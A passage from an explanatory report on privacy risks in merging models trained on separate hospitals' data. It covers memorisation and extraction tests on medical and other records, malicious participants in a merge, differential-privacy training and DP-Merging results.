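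Kim and colleagues' full method repeats the process in rounds. Each round trains specialists, tests many merges of them, and uses the results to choose the best merge and new data mixtures. The next round starts from the merged model. This method had the highest average score of those they compared on both models they tested. Without a new search, the chosen recipe also raised a smaller model's average to 37.5, from 34.1 for an equal merge, although its mathematics score fell from 37.0 to 32.0.

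The obstacle for parties that cannot share data is that every model trains on the other parties' subjects. The repeated rounds also require the parties to coordinate, which a single upload avoids.

### Building the mixtures from public material

Owners could use public data on the same subject in place of one another's private data. This looks feasible for mathematics and programming, because there is plenty of public material and Kim and colleagues' examples came from public collections. But their mixtures drew on the same datasets that the other models used. They did not test substitutes from a different source, which is what separate owners would use.

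A simpler plan is for all the owners to add the same public dataset. If it makes up 30 per cent of each owner's training data, the rough calculation gives a distance of 0.7 times the original and a merge gap of about 49 per cent of the original. This reduction is still useful, but much smaller than the one from mixing in the other parties' subjects.

For hospitals A, B and C, public scans from many makes of scanner could stop each model from depending too heavily on its own hospital's equipment. The hospitals could agree on the scans in advance without revealing anything about their patients. Because their models learn the same task, they would also start with more in common than a mathematics model and a programming model, and might need less public data.

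Public scans would help least with the rare disease. If there were enough good public examples of it, the hospitals would have little reason to combine their 50 cases. Synthetic scans could make up for the shortage, but a generator would have to learn from C's five patients and might reveal information about them. FlexOlmo's method of finding public lookalikes would not make up for it either, because it can only select documents that already exist, and Shi and colleagues considered their selections too small to train experts.

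## Tests of what weights reveal, and the cost of protecting them

The weights that hospital C sends to the combiner might also reveal information about its patients. Researchers measure this risk by attacking trained models.

In an extraction test, researchers often have the model continue a piece of text and compare the result with the real records. Membership inference tests only whether a record was in the training data. It can succeed because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. This gap in confidence is greatest in an overfitted model, which has learned the quirks of its examples instead of general patterns.

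Both kinds of test need a comparison with records the model never saw. If a model predicts that a patient with diabetes takes metformin, it may have learned what doctors usually prescribe. Memorisation is a more likely explanation if the model predicts more accurately for patients in its training data than for similar patients outside it.

### FlexOlmo's extraction test

Shi and colleagues ran an extraction test on FlexOlmo's mathematics data. They gave the model the opening of each of 10,000 documents and generated ten continuations for each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original.

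| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Owner's mathematics expert, tested as a complete model | 1.6% |
| Combined FlexOlmo model | 0.7% |
| Control model, deliberately overfitted on a small dataset | 60% |

The public model could complete a few documents because some openings have only one natural continuation. The control confirms that the attack finds memorised text when there is plenty of it.

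The 0.7 per cent figure applies to someone using the finished model. But the combiner receives the mathematics expert separately and can run it without the other owners' experts, so the relevant figure for the combiner is 1.6 per cent. At that rate, the combiner could recover 160 of hospital C's 10,000 records, whereas the EDPB's test for an anonymous model requires the risk to be insignificant for every patient.

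Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound for their own datasets, because the mathematics expert was trained on its data three times. C has far less data. If its records came to 20 million tokens and it followed FlexOlmo's recipe of 50 billion training tokens, it would train on them 2,500 times, compared with 100 for the overfitted control. C could train for much less time, but these results don't show how short the training would have to be to be safe.

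Shi and colleagues consider FlexOlmo usable as it is for owners who can tolerate a small leak. They advise owners of private or sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy.

### Tests on medical records

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested a public language model with nine billion weights after training it further on 378,035 notes from American family practices, with the names left in. The notes described 26,948 patients, each with at least one sensitive diagnosis.

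The researchers then tested how well attackers with different amounts of knowledge could tell which patients had each of six conditions, including HIV, depression and a past abortion. The score in the table is the chance that the attack ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much higher the score was for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it.

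| What the attacker knows | Average score | Difference due to training |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, occupation and similar facts | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.568 | +0.020 |
| The same again, with some medications | 0.593 | +0.024 |
| Details of the latest appointment | 0.739 | +0.223 |

The appointment details were the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice. A relative or a billing clerk might know all of these. With these details, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and 95.9 per cent of the model's outputs contained at least one passage copied word for word from that patient's notes. The copied text came from nearly three different notes on average, so details of one visit could bring up text about other visits. A combiner might not have such details, but another hospital that had treated the same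 patient could have them.

Not all copied text is revealing, and 36 per cent of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The diagnosis scores cover only the outputs that mentioned the condition, which for HIV were about a third of the total. Removing the names before training would probably have lowered the risk without eliminating it. Ronaghi and colleagues present the results as evidence that such leaks can happen, and expect the rate to vary with the model and the data.

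Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, which makes a model more likely to memorise it. Deleting exact duplicates would not fully solve this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

The risk of extraction also depends on the kind of information. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes tests on records from a Munich hospital. Names remained at risk after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could make dates and postcodes harder to extract than from the original model.

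A November 2026 study by Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found much less. The researchers trained a small model on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients. These were sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, with no written notes. When given just enough of a history to identify one patient, the model was no more likely to produce a depression diagnosis for patients in the training data than for others. Among patients who had the diagnosis, the rates were 16.4 per cent for those in the training data and 16.8 per cent for the others.

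Stibbe and colleagues also trained a second model in which they gave each patient a random label, A or B. Because the labels were random, the model could do better than guessing only by memorising them. On the same scale as before, it scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others. It had memorised something, but too little to identify most patients' labels confidently. A control model that the researchers deliberately overfitted on 1,000 patients scored a perfect 1.000.

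The two studies differ in many ways, but the number of weights per patient is especially relevant to the hospitals. Ronaghi and colleagues' model, which leaked, had about 334,000 weights per patient, and Stibbe and colleagues' had about 217. A seven-billion-weight model would have 117,000 per patient at A and 700,000 at C, which is much closer to the ratio in Ronaghi and colleagues' model.

### What a failed attack proves

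Stibbe and colleagues point out that their depression result does not rule out memorisation. They deliberately supplied short histories, and the diagnosis may have come later in a patient's record than the period the test covered. Someone with more information about a patient, or a better method, might succeed where they failed.

Standard tests can also be too weak. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites research from 2022 showing that the usual membership inference test substantially underestimates how much models reveal. A hospital whose model passed that test in 2021 could reasonably have thought the model was safe and been wrong. The hospital must also consider future attacks, because it cannot recall weights it has already sent.

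The tests are still useful for finding models that leak training data. If a hospital can extract patients' notes from its own model, it knows it must not send the model. Testers can check whether a test detects leakage by trying it on a planted label or an overfitted control model.

### Malicious participants

Besides the combiner, a party that contributes a model can also be an attacker. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Zhenyuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that adding one malicious model to a merge raised leakage of the other parties' personal data by 3.9 per cent on average and membership leakage by 17.4 per cent. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, and it would hide which party sent the harmful model.

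A hospital also cannot rely on keeping part of its model private. In *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging*, Wu, Hao and Lim tested what happens when parties share only some of their models' layers. A participant with some knowledge of the victim's data, shared layers or model design could often closely imitate the victim's complete model. The attack copies the model's behavior, not its training data, but that would be enough to harm a company whose model is a trade secret. Wu and colleagues call partial sharing "not a privacy guarantee" and recommend a trusted combiner, so that participants never see one another's layers.

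### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The usual method of training with differential privacy changes each training step as follows.

1. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients and add random noise to the total.
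4. Use the noisy total to update the weights.

Suppose the limit is 1 and one patient's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The software scales it down to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. No patient can then move the total by more than 1, and adding noise of about that size makes it hard to tell whether a particular patient was in the batch.

If 1,000 patients push the weights in the same direction, they can move the total by up to 1,000, and the noise hardly matters. C's five rare-disease patients can move it by at most 5. The noise therefore obscures rare patterns much more than common ones, which is a problem for hospitals that want to combine models because of a rare disease. The signal from those five patients can build up over many steps, but each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

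That budget is epsilon, written ε. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, $M$ is the training method and $S$ is any set of possible results, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small failure probability, δ. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8.

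Suppose an attacker's test wrongly flags 1 per cent of the patients who were not in the training data. Ignoring δ, the test can correctly flag at most 2.7 per cent of the patients who were in the data if ε is 1, at most 55 per cent if ε is 4, and at most nearly all of them if ε is 8. Real attacks usually flag far fewer patients than these limits allow, but at an ε of 8 the formal guarantee to an individual patient is very weak.

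The failure probability, δ, matters too. Some researchers set it to one divided by the number of records, which for C would be one in 10,000. A procedure that published each record with that probability would satisfy the definition and would on average expose one of C's patients. The noise used in training does not fail this way, but a much smaller δ would rule out that procedure. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could be re-identified.

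The guarantee normally covers one record, but a patient may have many. Patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had about 14 notes each. If each note were protected with an ε of 1, the guarantee for a whole patient could be as weak as an ε of 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. A hospital should therefore limit each patient's total influence, for example by combining all of a patient's notes into one gradient before shrinking it.

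*VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much capability a model loses when developers use this protection from the beginning. Google trained a language model with one billion weights at an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The company tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation, although it had found some in every earlier non-private model in the same family. But the model scored 11.2 on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 for a recent non-private model of the same size. Google's researchers judge it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

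Even VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people or whole documents. If the same text appears twice in the training data, the guarantee treats each copy separately.

VaultGemma also needed large batches to reduce the effect of the noise. They averaged about 518,000 pieces of text, more than five times the number of records at A, B and C combined. Fine-tuning should be easier, because the hospitals would start from a public model that has already learned a lot without noise.

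### Merging private models

If each hospital trains with differential privacy, the combiner can merge the finished models without further loss of privacy. The guarantee covers anything calculated from those models, including the merged model. It also protects C against a malicious participant, who may be able to change the merged model but cannot learn more from C's weights than the guarantee allows.

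However, the combiner must not go back to the records. If it sends several candidate models to the hospitals and picks one by its test scores, those scores come from patients' records. They therefore need their own added noise, or they must be computed on separate patients, whom the guarantee does not cover.

Merging models trained with differential privacy loses much more accuracy than merging ordinary ones. In *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (August 2026), the paper that defines the merge gap, Liu and colleagues trained separate private models for eight image tasks and eight language tasks. With ViT-B/32 and an ε of 4, the separate image models averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy. Merging them with WUDI-Merging reduced this by 23.2 points, to 56.5 per cent. The same method lost only 6.5 points in Abdel Hameed and colleagues' tests without differential privacy. The difference is large, but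 the comparison is rough because the training settings differed and Liu and colleagues give no non-private results of their own.

They trace the extra loss to the noise and the shrunken gradients, which leave the private models where the loss has higher curvature and move their weights further from the shared starting model. Both effects grow as ε gets smaller, and both increase the merge gap.

Their method, DP-Merging, has a remedy for each effect. To find flatter regions of the loss, where nearby weights also have a low loss, each party computes a noisy gradient, takes a small trial step in the direction that increases the loss, and computes a second noisy gradient there. It then updates the original weights with the second gradient. Each update uses the records twice, and both uses count towards ε.

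To limit drift, each update also pulls the weights slightly back towards the public starting model. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the pull depends only on the public model and on weights that the guarantee already covers.

The table shows average scores at an ε of 4, with ViT-B/32 for images and RoBERTa-Large for language. "Standard" means ordinary private training before the merge.

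| Merging method | Images, standard | Images, DP-Merging | Language, standard | Language, DP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.0 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 54.2 | 58.1 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| TIES | 57.5 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| WUDI-Merging | 56.5 | 60.8 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

DP-Merging improved the scores in every case, and both of its remedies contributed. For TIES on the image tasks, the score rose from 57.5 to 60.7 with the flatness step alone and to 59.8 with only the pull towards the starting model. But TIES had scored 22.2 points below the separate private models, and the two remedies together recovered only 4.6 of those points. The losses were smaller on the language tasks, where the separate private models averaged 80.6.

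Liu and colleagues also varied the privacy budget, using TIES throughout.

| ε | Largest change in any probability | Images, standard | Images, DP-Merging | Language, standard | Language, DP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 46.1 | 52.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 52.8 | 58.6 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 55 times | 57.5 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 62.0 | 66.7 | 76.3 | 77.8 |

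The image scores look worse when compared with the public starting model, which reached 48.2 per cent in Abdel Hameed and colleagues' tests without any fine-tuning. Ordinary private training at an ε of 1 followed by TIES did not improve on that score, and DP-Merging improved on it by only four points.

Better settings might narrow the gap, though nobody has yet shown by how much. Liu and colleagues used batches of only 16 examples, and private training generally works better with large batches. Their tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and textures, were also unrelated to one another, whereas the hospitals would train for the same diagnosis.

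### Patients who appear in more than one dataset

Liu and colleagues' guarantee for the whole set of models assumes that each record belongs to only one party. Under this assumption, if every model has an ε of 4, a person in one dataset is protected at an ε of 4, however many parties take part. The assumption fails for a patient treated at both A and B, because that patient's data influence two models.

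Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, study the extreme case, in which every model is trained on the same dataset. Their purpose is different: to help a company that already has several versions of a model, each with a different level of privacy, produce a version at another level without retraining.

They prove that if the combiner knows only each model's privacy figures, it must assume that a weighted average could reveal as much as all the models released together. The privacy losses then add up, and in some cases the average really is that revealing. For example, suppose a hospital publishes its patients' average age twice, each time with fresh noise of about ten years. Averaging the two figures reduces the noise to about seven years, so the result is more accurate and more revealing than either figure alone.

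This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings. In both papers, merging reveals nothing beyond what the separate models already reveal, but a person's data influenced all the models in Yin and colleagues' setting and only one in Liu and colleagues'.

A patient of both A and B has records in the training data of both models, so the privacy losses can add up. With an ε of 4 at each hospital, the combined figure could be as high as 8, which raises the largest possible change from a factor of 55 to nearly 3,000. Yin and colleagues can prove tighter limits for an average of the models if they know exactly how each was trained, but so far only for training that uses every record at every step. Those limits apply to what someone could learn from the average alone. The combiner normally sees both models, so the full sum applies to it.

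Patients with rare diseases are probably more likely to appear in more than one hospital's data, because their doctors are more likely to refer them to other hospitals. A trusted office could compare coded patient lists and assign each shared patient to one hospital before training. If that is impossible, the hospitals can divide the privacy budget. To keep patients treated at any two hospitals within a total ε of 4, each hospital would have to train at an ε of 2. In Liu and colleagues' tests, reducing ε from 4 to 2 lowered DP-Merging's score with TIES from 62.1 to 58.6 on the image tasks and from 76.5 to 70.6 on the language tasks.
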